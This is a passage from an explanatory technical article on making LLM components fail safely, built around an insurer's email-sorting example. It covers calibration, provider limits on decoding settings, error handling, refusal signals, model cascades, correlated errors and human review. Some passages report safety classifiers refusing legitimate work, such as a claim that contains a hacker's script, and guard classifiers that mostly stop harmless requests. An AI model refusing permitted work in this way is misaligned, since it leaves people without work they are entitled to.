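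Kumaran and colleagues used this method to correct GPT-4o's reported confidence, dividing its log-probabilities by 4.1. The correction was useful, but sampling at a temperature of 4.1 would have made the model choose a different option about 43% of the time on a question where its top option had a raw probability of 99%.

Because the method fits only one number, it can't correct a model that is overconfident in some ranges and accurate in others. In the earlier example, the insurer's component was right about 86% of the time when it reported 0.95. With two categories, a $T$ of 1.62 corrects the 0.95 to 0.86, but it also lowers a reported 0.98 to 0.92, even though the component was right about 96% of the time at that score.

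Temperature scaling can also change how emails rank by top probability when there are three or more categories. Suppose one email has probabilities of 60%, 40% and 0%, and another has 58%, 21% and 21%. With $T$ = 0.5, the top probabilities become 69% and 79%, so the second email moves ahead of the first. An insurer that adds temperature scaling therefore has to refit its threshold, and should check whether the new order separates right from wrong answers better or worse than the old one.

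### The min-p dispute

Min-p became popular on evidence that later proved unreliable. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen et al., 2024) introduced the method and claimed that it produced better and more varied text than top-p and other rules, especially at high temperatures. The paper supported this with benchmark scores, ratings by human readers and a language model, and figures for how many software projects used min-p. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, selected the paper for one of its few oral presentations in 2025.

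Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) re-examined all four kinds of evidence. They found that the original analysis of the human ratings left out some data and used statistical tests incorrectly. With the full data, min-p did not beat the other rules in quality, diversity or the trade-off between them. The original researchers then ran a new study with human readers, which Schaeffer and colleagues say also shows no advantage. The method behind the language-model ratings was unclear. The original researchers also withdrew their initial adoption figures after Schaeffer and colleagues could not substantiate them.

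Min-p's advantage on benchmarks disappeared once Schaeffer and colleagues tried the same number of settings for every sampling rule. Trying more settings tends to raise the best score even if all the settings are equally good. If chance moves each score by about 1 point (one standard deviation), the best of two settings will on average score about 0.6 points above their true level, and the best of ten about 1.5 points above it. Roig's comparison of temperature zero with the best of three higher temperatures has the same bias.

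None of this shows that min-p is worse than top-p, and for a component that returns labels, the choice may not matter. At temperature 1, top-p at 0.9 and min-p at 0.2 both keep two categories for the 70% email and only "home" for the 99% email. An insurer that still wants to compare decoding settings should try the same number for each rule, then test the best ones on labelled emails that it didn't use to choose them.

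## What model interfaces let an operator set and detect

Operators often can't change the temperature of the newest commercial models. The main control is now reasoning effort, which sets how much the model reasons before it answers. OpenAI also doesn't return token probabilities when its models reason, so operators lose one of the better confidence signals. To fail fast, they therefore have to rely more on their own code to detect bad replies from what the interface returns.

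### The current rules on decoding settings

Providers restricted decoding settings in stages. Anthropic warned developers that the Claude 4.5 models of 2025 accepted either a temperature or a top-p value in a request, but not both. OpenAI's GPT-5 reasoning models accepted only the default temperature of 1. A developer who tried to set GPT-5 nano's temperature to 0.1 posted the resulting error message in the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*.

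This year the three largest providers extended the restrictions to their main models:

| Models | Custom temperature and top-p | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models | Rejected with an error | April 2026 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Ignored | July 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Not supported | September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra | Supported only with reasoning off | September and October 2026 |

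Anthropic returns an HTTP 400 (invalid request) error if a program sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default. Recent versions of its Python library no longer define these fields, so a program that uses them fails before it sends a request.

Google ignores the same three settings for now but says that future model generations will return a 400 error for them. *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash*, Google's guide to a model released in September, tells developers to remove them. Gemini 4, released in October, is a new generation, so an operator should leave them out there too. Frequency and presence penalties, which discourage repetition, have caused an error since July, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*.

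OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and token probabilities from any request whose reasoning effort is not "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no "none" level, so they never accept these settings. The rules differ between models released weeks apart, so an operator who moves to GPT-6.2 should check them again.

### Reasons and objections

The providers have explained little. Anthropic recommends prompting to guide a model and correctly adds that a temperature of 0 never guaranteed identical outputs, as the 80 different texts about Richard Feynman showed. But a low temperature did make outputs more consistent in Larsen's tests, and developers have lost that benefit.

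Google suggests writing explicit rules into the system instruction "to improve determinism". This can work if the model's answers vary because the task is ambiguous. For example, the insurer could state that damage to a building always counts as a home claim, and the model would then put more probability on "home". But an instruction cannot make the model pick the most likely token every time.

For GPT-5, one developer in the forum thread could find no justification from OpenAI for the change and guessed that the service adjusts sampling itself while the model reasons. The same developer pointed out that classification needs the top choice, not a random alternative, and this applies to the insurer's component. Others reported that the change unexpectedly broke their code, and some went back to GPT-4.1.

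Many of the complaints are about documentation. Developers in *Request for Compatibility Matrix* compiled their own table of which OpenAI models accept which settings. In another thread, *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, a developer asked OpenAI to list the affected models in its reference.

Sampling loses little accuracy compared with greedy decoding if the model is nearly certain of its answer. For the earlier email with 70% for "home" and 30% for "motor", a single sample is right 58% of the time, the majority of five samples is right 63% of the time, and greedy decoding is right 70% of the time. The five samples can also serve as a confidence signal.

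### Ignored settings and rejected settings

One developer in the GPT-5 thread complained that the interface doesn't simply "eat" the settings it can't use. Fail-fast design favors rejecting them, because the first call then returns an error that names the setting. If the interface ignored the setting instead, it would return a normal reply and the operator would go on believing that the setting worked. Shore's program had the same fault when a configuration entry was missing and it silently used 10 connections.

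Google's changes this autumn could cause such a failure even if no one changes the code. On 8 October, Google deprecated Gemini 3.5 Flash and began routing requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A program that had asked the older model for a temperature of 0 now gets the newer one at its default temperature. Requests still succeed, even though the new model and the new temperature each call for a new threshold.

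Rejecting a request because of its settings can also stop a working system. NeMo Guardrails, Nvidia's open-source toolkit for putting checks around language models, includes self-checks that use a model to judge whether a message breaks the operator's rules. The self-checks set the temperature to 0.001, presumably to make the verdicts as repeatable as possible. Models that accept only the default temperature rejected these requests, which broke the self-checks. The developer siva01 reported a similar problem in Drupal, a system for managing websites: its AI assistant couldn't use GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2 because the assistant sent a top-p value.

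An error of this kind is useful only if the surrounding code handles it well. If the code treats a safety check that failed to run as a pass, the guard is off and nobody knows. Treating it as a block turns away every customer, but the problem is hard to overlook.

Software between the operator and the provider can also silently ignore settings that the provider would reject. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, documents that some sampling settings are ignored, although Anthropic's own interface rejects them. In its guide to GPT-5.6, OpenRouter describes stripping certain newer fields from a request if the receiving provider doesn't support them, so that requests that fall back to another model keep working. This improves availability, but the operator can't tell from a successful reply which settings took effect.

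An operator can test whether a model interface ignores temperature by sending a request with many good answers, such as "name a town", twenty times at temperature 0 and twenty times at 1. If the two sets of answers are equally varied, the setting probably does nothing. Running the test on a schedule would also catch a change like Google's.

### What the operator can still set

Reasoning effort usually has three to six levels. Claude Opus 5 has five, from "low" to "max", and defaults to "high". GPT-6.1 Terra has the same five plus "none". More effort can improve accuracy on difficult inputs but uses more time and tokens. Anthropic warns that "max" can lead to diminishing returns and to overthinking on simple tasks. Google recommends the "minimal" level of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite for high-volume classification and extraction.

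The effort setting is a poor substitute for a stopping rule. In tests by Kirichenko and colleagues, longer reasoning made a model more accurate but did not make it abstain more often. Effort levels also vary between models. Anthropic changed the number of tokens each level corresponds to between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, and advises developers to test the levels again. The insurer should refit its threshold at the same time.

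With some GPT-6 models, the insurer has to choose between reasoning and token probabilities, which can serve as a confidence signal. GPT-6 Luna can run at temperature 0 and report token probabilities when effort is set to "none". With reasoning on, it may sort difficult emails better, but it doesn't report the probabilities, so the insurer needs another confidence signal. Losing the probabilities matters less than it seems, since they provide little information once a model has reasoned its way to a label.

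Checking whether repeated answers agree still works, and it is cheap with a small model. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists Luna at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. If each of five calls reads 1,000 tokens and writes 500, processing the email costs about 0.2 cents, compared with €4 for the clerk. But the insurer can't adjust the temperature for those calls, so it has to accept however much disagreement the default produces.

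A token limit caps the length of a reply. It bounds the cost of an endless loop and makes the loop detectable, but it can't improve an answer, and setting it too low causes failures. On recent Claude and Gemini models, the limit covers thinking as well as the visible answer. Suppose the insurer's component ran on Claude Opus 4.8 without thinking, with a limit of 100 tokens for a short label and a policy number. If the insurer switches to Opus 5, which thinks by default, the model may use up the 100 tokens before it writes the label.

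An output schema is a machine-readable description of the reply's format, such as a category from a fixed list and a ten-digit policy number. The provider's software typically enforces it by excluding tokens that would break the format. Schemas have become more important because Claude and Gemini no longer let developers write the start of a reply (prefilling), which was a common way to force a format. OpenAI also offers a Decisions API, generally available since October, which returns typed answers to as many as 400 questions per request.

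A schema prevents malformed replies but not wrong ones, and it can hide uncertainty. If the list doesn't include "unclear", the model has to assign one of the three categories even to the email about the boat on the ferry.

Prompts can make a model more or less likely to stop. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as more likely than earlier models to ask for clarification, and offers sample instructions that tell it to "bias towards action" and avoid unsolicited warnings. Those instructions suit a programmer waiting for finished work, but if the insurer copied them, they could suppress the hesitation it wants to detect. Prompts also don't enforce a threshold, and Kumaran and colleagues found that models apply a stated one unreliably.

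Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, still have all the old controls. The hosting company EmpirioLabs offers Google's Gemma 4 26B with temperatures from 0 to 2 and an adjustable top-p. It describes 0 as deterministic, but operators can't safely assume that on a shared server. An operator who runs the model on its own machines can also read the token probabilities and internal activations, and can prevent the model from changing without notice. But it has to maintain the servers and retest after software updates. The best open models are also some months behind the best commercial ones.

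### Signs of failure that code can check

Most technical failures show up in the status code or in a field that gives the reason why generation stopped:

| What happened | What the code sees | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic rose too quickly | HTTP 429 with the code "slow_down" (OpenAI) | Wait, then retry |
| The model is overloaded | HTTP 503 (OpenAI) | Wait, then retry |
| The account reached its spending cap | HTTP 429 (OpenAI) | Alert the operator, use the fallback |
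| The request is invalid | HTTP 400 | Alert a developer, use the fallback |
| No reply arrived in time | The program's own timer runs out | Retry once |
| The reply hit the length limit | A stop reason or status that marks it as incomplete | Discard it, use the fallback |
| The reply is empty or breaks the schema | Parsing fails | Use the fallback |
| A safety classifier declined | HTTP 200 with the stop reason "refusal" (Anthropic) | Use the fallback, count it separately |

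OpenAI has distinguished "slow_down" errors from overload errors since 2 September. Both may include a Retry-After header that gives the wait time. If the header is missing, the program should wait longer after each failed attempt. A spending cap returns the same 429 status code as a traffic spike, so code that checks only the status code will keep retrying, even though retries won't help until someone raises the cap or the month ends.

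Truncated text can be hard to recognise without the stop reason. A cut-off JSON object usually fails to parse, but an acknowledgement letter that ends after its second paragraph looks complete. The time limit also needs checking whenever the insurer raises the reasoning effort, because a ten-second limit that suited "low" may stop good replies at "high".

### Refusals that arrive as successes

Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists three ways Claude models can refuse. A safety classifier, a kind of guard classifier run by the provider, can stop the request. The interface can return a 400 error because the input failed validation. The model can also decline in ordinary text, with no marker to identify the refusal. If the output must follow a schema, that text will either fail to parse or never appear, because the model has to choose one of the permitted categories.

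Most monitoring software records a classifier refusal as a success. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a refusal arrives as HTTP 200, the code for a successful request, with the stop reason "refusal". The content is empty if the classifier stopped the request before the model wrote anything. If it intervened later, the reply may contain partial text, which the program should discard. In a batch job, the refused item has the result "succeeded". A dashboard that counts error codes will therefore show no errors even if the component refuses every email.

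The reply normally names one of five policy areas: cyber harm, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's private reasoning, and other harms. The category can also be empty, so code should check the stop reason instead. Legitimate work can trigger these classifiers. A customer whose smart lock was hacked might paste the attacker's script into a home insurance claim and get a refusal for cyber harm.

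Anthropic charges for refusals that come before any output only in categories where it measures few false positives. As of September 2026, these were biology, competing models and reasoning extraction. Cyber harm and the general category were not included, which suggests that false positives are more common there.

A developer can trigger a reasoning-extraction refusal by accident. For example, an insurer that wants an audit trail might add a field called "reasoning" to its output schema, and Anthropic lists such fields among the common causes of this refusal. Asking for a short explanation of the answer is allowed. Anthropic recommends no fallback model for this category and tells developers to change the prompt instead.

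For most other refusals, an operator can switch on automatic fallback, which is still in beta, by adding one parameter to the request. If a classifier declines the request, Anthropic's servers run it on another Claude model chosen for that refusal category and return a single reply. The operator can instead name up to three models to try in order. Another model may be allowed to answer because Anthropic sets safeguards for each model according to its capability. The refusal stands for categories with no recommended fallback.

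Only a classifier's refusal triggers this mechanism. If a request fails because of overload, a rate limit or a server error, the program receives the error and must handle it. A wrong or doubtful answer does not trigger the mechanism either, so an operator who wants a stronger model to take over when confidence is low must build that separately.

If the fallback model is overloaded, Anthropic skips the fallback and returns the original refusal, with the name of a model that the program could try directly. A busy hour can therefore raise the number of refusals even if the emails are no different. Anthropic advises operators to secure enough capacity on the fallback model, log each refusal and each reply served by a fallback, and set an alert on the gap between the two counts.

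The "model" field at the top of the reply identifies which model answered. A marker in the content shows where one model handed over to another, and a usage record lists every attempt. The marker alone isn't enough to identify the model, because after a fallback Anthropic may send later turns of the same conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Those replies carry no marker because no model declined on those turns.

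The insurer needs this information because it fitted its threshold to one model. A score of 0.97 from the fallback model may mean a different chance of being right. Until the insurer has fitted a separate threshold for the fallback model, that model's answers should go to the clerk.

### The email component in pseudocode

The sketch below combines these checks for the insurer. It allows two attempts per email, and its circuit breaker opens after five failures in a row.

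```
THRESHOLDS = {"main-model": 0.97}     # one per tested model

function sort_email(email):
    if not readable(email) or too_long(email):
        return clerk(email, ["failed input check"])

    for attempt in [1, 2]:
        # after a pause, an open breaker lets one trial call through
        if breaker.blocks_call():
            return clerk(email, ["model calls suspended"])

        reply = call_model(email, time_limit = 10 seconds)

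        if reply.timed_out or reply.error in ["slow_down", "overloaded"]:
            breaker.record_failure()
            if attempt == 1:
                wait(reply.retry_after or 2 seconds)
            continue

        if reply.error:               # invalid request, spending cap
            breaker.record_failure()
            alert_developers(reply.error)
            return clerk(email, [reply.error])

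        if reply.stop_reason == "refusal":
            breaker.record_success()
            count_refusal(reply.category or "none given")
            return clerk(email, ["refused by safety classifier"])

        if reply.truncated or not matches_schema(reply.text):
            breaker.record_failure()
            return clerk(email, ["incomplete or malformed reply"])

        breaker.record_success()
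        answer = parse(reply.text)
        problems = []

        if answer.category == "unclear":
            problems.add("no clear category")
        if answer.policy_number not in email.text:
            problems.add("policy number not in email")
        if answer.policy_number not in policy_database:
            problems.add("unknown policy number")
        if reply.model not in THRESHOLDS:
            problems.add("no threshold for this model")
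        else if confidence(email, answer) < THRESHOLDS[reply.model]:
            problems.add("low confidence")

        if problems is empty:
            return claims_software(email, answer)
        return clerk(email, problems)

    return clerk(email, ["no reply after two attempts"])
```

During an outage, the first two emails use up two attempts each. The third email's first attempt is the fifth failure, so the breaker opens, and that email and all later ones go to the clerk without a call to the model. Malformed and truncated replies also count as failures, so a provider update that breaks the format opens the breaker too. Refusals don't count, because a few unusual claims in a row shouldn't shut down the service for everyone else.

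The code retries only when the service was slow or busy. It never retries when an answer was refused or scored too low, since a second sample might pass by luck. If the confidence function makes extra calls to compare answers, those calls need the same time limit and circuit breaker. Many providers' client libraries also retry failed calls automatically. The insurer should turn that off, or its two attempts could become six.

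## Experiments on handing work to a fallback

A handover helps only if the fallback does better than the component on the inputs handed over. These are mostly difficult inputs, on which a stronger model often makes the same mistakes as the component and people often accept a wrong suggestion. Even so, tests show that sending only the doubtful inputs to a stronger model can keep most of that model's accuracy at a fraction of the price. Staff can correct errors that the models share, but only if they keep up with the work and check it carefully.

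For the insurer, the choices look like this, assuming that a call to a stronger model costs about a cent:

| What takes over | Cost per email | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger model | About 1 cent | The email is hard for both models |
| A different model of similar strength | Under 1 cent | Both models share a misconception |
| Fixed rules or search | Almost nothing | Nobody foresaw that kind of email |
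| A clerk | €4 and a wait | The queue is too long, or the clerk trusts a wrong suggestion |
| A notice that no answer is available | The customer's time | The customer gives up |

During an outage, a model from another provider is a good replacement, because the outage is unrelated to how hard the emails are. The insurer has to build this fallback itself, since Anthropic's automatic fallback covers only refusals.

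Rules and search keep working when every model is down, but quality drops. In the customer-service system in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026), the top search result was the right help entry about 57% of the time. When an LLM read the results and chose one, its choice was right about 81% of the time.

### How a cascade works

A cascade is a chain of models, usually ordered from cheap to expensive. With two models, it works like this:

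1. The cheap model answers the email, and the code computes a confidence score.
2. If the score reaches the threshold, the system uses that answer.
3. Otherwise, the stronger model gets the email and answers it from scratch.
4. The system uses the stronger model's answer, or abstains if that model's own score is too low.

If a call to the cheap model costs 0.1 cents, a call to the stronger model costs 1 cent, and 15% of emails go on to the stronger model, the average cost per email is 0.1 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.25 cents. This is a quarter of the cost of sending every email straight to the stronger model.

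FrugalGPT popularised the design in 2023 with chains of three models. In 2024, Gupta and colleagues improved the score by combining the uncertainty of individual tokens. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tested cascades for grading educational assessments, each pairing a small and a large model from the same family. Compared with using only the large model, the cascades cut costs by 76% for Claude, 49% for GPT and 81% for Gemini, and cut median response times by 61 to 82%. For Claude and GPT, the loss in grading agreement was too small to distinguish from chance.

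A cascade usually needs only two models. In *Is Escalation Worth It?*, Bouchard (2026) built cascades from a pool of eight models, including GPT-4o and MiniMax-M2.7, and tested them on five benchmarks with nine confidence scores. Two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model for the same budget. Allowing three, four or five models brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the gain in the others was never more than 0.43 points.

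A cascade can also abstain before calling its stronger model. In *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*, Zellinger, Liu and Thomson (2025) set two confidence thresholds for the cheap model. The system uses the cheap model's answer if its confidence is above the upper threshold, calls the stronger model if it is between the two, and abstains if it is below the lower one. This works because the same questions tend to be hard for different models, so when the cheap model's confidence is very low, the stronger model would often abstain too.

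Experiments with 16 pairs of Llama, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 models on six benchmarks compared early abstention with chains in which only the last model could abstain. On average, early abstention cut costs by 13.0% and errors by 5.0%, from 13.7% to 13.0% of all questions. It also raised the abstention rate by 4.1 percentage points, or about six additional abstentions for each error avoided. A combined measure of cost, errors and abstentions improved by 2.2% on average but got 2.0% worse on trivia questions.

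Early abstention makes sense when calls to the large model are expensive and abstaining is cheap. The insurer is in the opposite position, since abstaining early would save it a cent per email but cost it €4 for a clerk. Trying the large model first pays off if it can reliably settle even one in 400 of these emails.

### When the cheap model's confidence is enough

Moving an email up is worthwhile if the stronger model's chance of being right, $q$, exceeds the cheap model's chance, $p$, by enough to pay for the call:

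$$q - p > \frac{C_m}{C_e}$$

Here $C_m$ is the cost of the stronger model's call and $C_e$ the cost of an error. For the insurer, the right-hand side is 0.01/50 = 0.0002, so the email should go to the stronger model whenever that model is even slightly more likely to be right. This is Chow's rule with a fallback that makes mistakes. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) extends it to agents by including the cost of their remaining steps, which strengthens the case for an early handover.

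If $q$ is the same for every email, say 0.96, a threshold on the cheap model's confidence is enough. It is still enough if $q$ is lower for difficult emails, as long as the gap between $q$ and $p$ widens as $p$ falls.

The shortcut fails when the stronger model is also likely to get the hard emails wrong. Suppose the cheap model has a 60% chance of sorting the storm email correctly and the stronger model 95%. For the email about the boat on the ferry, the chances are 40% and 41%. A confidence threshold sends the boat email to the stronger model first, although that model is hardly more likely to sort it correctly and the email should go to a clerk. The shortcut also fails if the second model is a specialist that is better only at motor claims. In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023), Jitkrittum and colleagues analysed these limits and proposed training the rule to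 predict how much the second model would improve on the first.

Bouchard derived a formula for how much a confidence score adds compared with moving up the same number of inputs at random, averaged over all possible numbers:

$$a_1(1-a_1)\left(A_1 - \tfrac12\right) - a_2(1-a_2)\left(A_2 - \tfrac12\right)$$

Suppose the cheap model is 80% accurate, the stronger model is 90% accurate, and the cheap model's score predicts that model's own errors with an AUROC of 0.85. The score adds 5.6 percentage points if it is unrelated to the stronger model's errors (AUROC 0.5), but only 2.9 points if it predicts those errors nearly as well (AUROC 0.8). A score that mostly measures how hard an email is for any model is therefore less useful in a cascade than its AUROC on the cheap model's answers suggests.

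In Bouchard's tests, though, predicting the improvement rarely made much difference. Rules trained to predict it from the text of the question and answer beat rules trained to predict only the cheap model's errors by 1.3 to 2.7 points on four of the five benchmarks. But the best plain token-probability score was never more than 0.7 points behind the best trained rule, and was ahead on two benchmarks. An insurer can start with the cheap model's confidence, then check on labelled emails whether the stronger model corrects what it receives.

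### When both models fail on the same emails

Suppose the cheap model answers 850 of 1,000 emails itself and gets 34 wrong, as before. It would have got 60 of the other 150 wrong. The stronger model gets 4% of all emails wrong, or 40 in 1,000. The result of the handover depends on where those 40 errors fall:

| Wrong answers per 1,000 emails | Stronger model's errors spread evenly | Stronger model fails where the cheap one does |
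|---|---|---|
| Among the 850 the cheap model answers | 34 | 34 |
| Among the 150 handed over | 6 | 40 |
| Total with the handover | 40 | 74 |
| Total without it | 94 | 94 |

If the stronger model's errors are spread evenly, the cascade makes as few mistakes as that model would alone. If they all fall on emails that the cheap model handed over and would also have got wrong, the handover removes 20 errors instead of 54. The stronger model is then wrong on 27% of the emails it receives, even though it is 96% accurate overall. The insurer therefore has to measure the stronger model's accuracy on the handed-over emails.

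Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may arise because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others.

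Two more papers found that different models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, worse than the best single model at 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), all three models in an ensemble gave the same wrong answer to about 6% of medical questions.

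Choosing a fallback from another company helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the rate at which two models are both wrong as

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho \sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are now their error rates and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. With error rates of 10% and 5%, both are wrong 0.5% of the time if the errors are independent and 5% of the time if they overlap completely.

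The researchers had 15 open models judge true and false statements and used probes to read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. In the example with error rates of 10% and 5%, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would reduce the joint error rate from 2.9% to 2.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and halving the second model's error rate would reduce it to 1.9%. Accuracy is therefore usually a better criterion than model family for choosing a fallback.

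A cascade that always returns one of its models' answers also has an accuracy ceiling, because it can't be right when all of them are wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All of them failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), 7.9% of programming tasks and 12.7% of science questions without answer options. Mistakes in the answer keys may account for some of these failures.

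Choosing a model for each question also failed to achieve most of the possible gain in accuracy. On a mix of easier benchmarks, the best of 15 models was 92.3% accurate, and choosing a model that answered correctly whenever there was one would have given 96.7%. Chen trained several routers, programs that pick a model from the question alone, and none reliably beat the best single model. GPT-5 mini, used as the router, picked the same model every time.

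A weaker model can help on selected inputs. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), the most accurate judge handed the items it was least confident about to less accurate judges. For three types of hallucination, accuracy was highest when it handed over 20 to 30% of items. For another type, every handover rate tested lowered accuracy.

### Staff as a queue

Clerks don't have exactly the same blind spots as the models, but their time is limited. Suppose the insurer receives 10,000 emails a day and the component's coverage is 90%. That sends 1,000 emails a day to clerks who can handle 600, so the backlog grows by 400 a day. After five days, 2,000 emails are waiting, and a new one waits 2,000/600, or about 3.3 working days.

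Raising coverage to 94% would match the inflow to the clerks' capacity but would never clear the backlog. At 95%, the clerks would receive 500 emails a day and clear the backlog in 20 days. The component would then answer 500 more emails a day, all of which it currently hands over as too doubtful. If 20% of those answers are wrong, the errors would cost €5,000 a day. Doubling the number of clerks would cost €2,400 a day, so loosening the threshold is cheaper only if fewer than about 10% of those answers are wrong. Hiring takes time, however. A stronger model between the component and the clerks would cost only €10 a day for 1,000 emails, and it would solve the capacity problem if it could reliably answer half of them.

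The threshold can also depend on the length of the queue. If the queue is so long that handing over one more email causes €6 worth of delay for others, a handover costs €10 instead of €4, and the insurer's threshold falls from 0.92 to 0.80. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, proved in a mathematical model that the best policy hands over fewer cases as the backlog grows and more as the AI becomes less reliable. A storm increases the backlog and makes the AI less reliable at the same time. Beyond a certain load, no policy in their model keeps both the error rate and the queue under control.

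For such cases, *SARC* (2026), a design for governing AI agents, requires a default decided in advance. If nobody can review an action while it is still reversible, the system denies it. Denying an insurance claim this way would be too harsh, but the insurer could tell the customer that the claim is pending and give a phone number for emergencies.

Handovers are often also the only source of new labels, because nobody checks an answer that goes straight to the claims software. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) show how this can mislead a system that adjusts its own threshold. If the component's first few answers at some confidence level happen to be right, the system stops handing over such emails and gets no more labels that could show the level is unreliable. Their algorithm treats a confidence level as unreliable until enough emails at that level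 have been reviewed.

They tested it in simulated queues with small Qwen models, using agreement among 20 answers as the confidence score. On medical questions, even when all 20 answers agreed, the 4-billion-parameter model was right only 79% of the time. On those questions, a rule that treated the scores as accurate had 20 to 65 times the avoidable cost of their best algorithm. The simulation assumes that experts are always right. As a simpler safeguard, an insurer can send clerks a small random sample of the emails that passed the threshold.

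### Whether reviewers catch the errors

A clerk who sees the component's suggested category may simply accept it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest.

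In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked AI ratings of teaching videos and caught 44% of the errors the researchers had planted. They also objected to 10% of the correct ratings. Larger errors were easier to spot, but experts still missed 45% of those that were off by four points. Experts who noticed an error often left their own rating unchanged.

If a review corrects only 44% of errors, it saves the insurer an average of €22 per €50 error. The threshold then falls to 1 − 4/22 = 0.82, because reviewing an email with less than an 18% chance of error would save less than the clerk's time costs.

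In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of the responses from AMIE, a medical model. Cardiologists who supervised the model caught most of these, and the combination made fewer errors overall. They could compare the responses with the patient's test results, which probably made the errors easier to find.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that withholding doubtful predictions partly offset the harm that wrong ones did to clinicians' decisions. But clinicians who were told that the AI had abstained missed more conditions that were present. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) had already found, with wildlife conservation data, that people's accuracy depends on what they are told about the AI's prediction and its decision to defer.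 The insurer could show clerks the email and the failed checks without the suggested category, and test whether this reduces their errors.

Learning-to-defer methods train the handover rule on the strengths of both the model and the person. This requires records of people's decisions on the same inputs, but a person's performance may vary. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) therefore makes the rule account for how much work a person has already done and sets upper and lower limits on their workload.

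Leaving the decision to the language model is less predictable. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) measured how confident models are when they escalate a case to a person without a set threshold. This confidence level differed by 38 percentage points between GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini. Decisions came close to optimal when models used extended reasoning and were told the costs, but the tests covered only yes-or-no predictions with known costs.

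### A translation system built to recover

*Failure-Aware Long-Form Translation* (Yu, 2026) describes a deployed system that translates long documents in chunks and displays the text as the model writes it. The live display makes a handover to a fallback harder, because the reader may already have seen part of a bad translation when the system detects the fault.

The system holds back the first 64 characters and checks them for copied source text or leaked instructions. If they pass, it displays them and streams the rest. When the model finishes, the system checks for empty, truncated or filtered output, untranslated text and large omissions before counting the chunk as complete.

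If the connection breaks partway through, the system keeps the complete paragraphs and, where it can match them to the source, complete sentences. Another model continues from there. After six failures in a row without progress, or 170 seconds, the system falls back to a reserve model, then an external machine-translation service, then an emergency one, all within a total limit of 240 seconds. It accepts a machine translation only if it covers all the remaining text, and labels it so the reader knows where it came from.

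Several of these choices came from failures in production. In one, a model returned a single fluent paragraph for a chunk of 30 paragraphs. The text passed every check then in place, so the saved document had 600 paragraphs instead of 629. In a replay of another recorded failure, an older version made 104 model calls because it kept trying retired models and models that had already failed. Excluding those models reduced the number to 32.

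Yu tested the published version of the recovery code with prepared cases:

| Choice | What the tests showed | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Holding back 64 characters | It hid all 235 characters of four bad openings | Whether another length works better |
| Checks on the finished text | They classified all 14 prepared outputs as intended | How often they miss real errors or stop good translations |
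| Keeping complete passages | It kept 31 characters across four interruptions, all cut at the right places | Whether the joined translation is consistent |
| Limits on attempts, and labels for fallback text | Two full scenarios ran without a violation | Whether the order of models is good, and how well the fallbacks translate |

These tests show that the code follows its rules, but not that the rules are good. For example, the check for omissions rejects a text only if it has both fewer than 70% of the source's paragraphs and less than 15% of its characters. If a model translated only 10 of 30 equally long paragraphs, each at about its original length, the output would have about 33% of the source's characters and pass. The system also has no confidence signal, so a complete and fluent mistranslation never triggers a fallback.

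## Guard classifiers in tests and in service: the case of Claude Fable 5

A guard classifier stops a request because the answer could do harm, even if the model could answer it well. The components discussed so far stop because their answers might be wrong. Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate guard stops mostly harmless ones. How much that matters depends on what the system does with a stopped request. The fullest public record of such guards concerns Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026 with guards that pass flagged requests to a weaker model.

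### From a score to a decision

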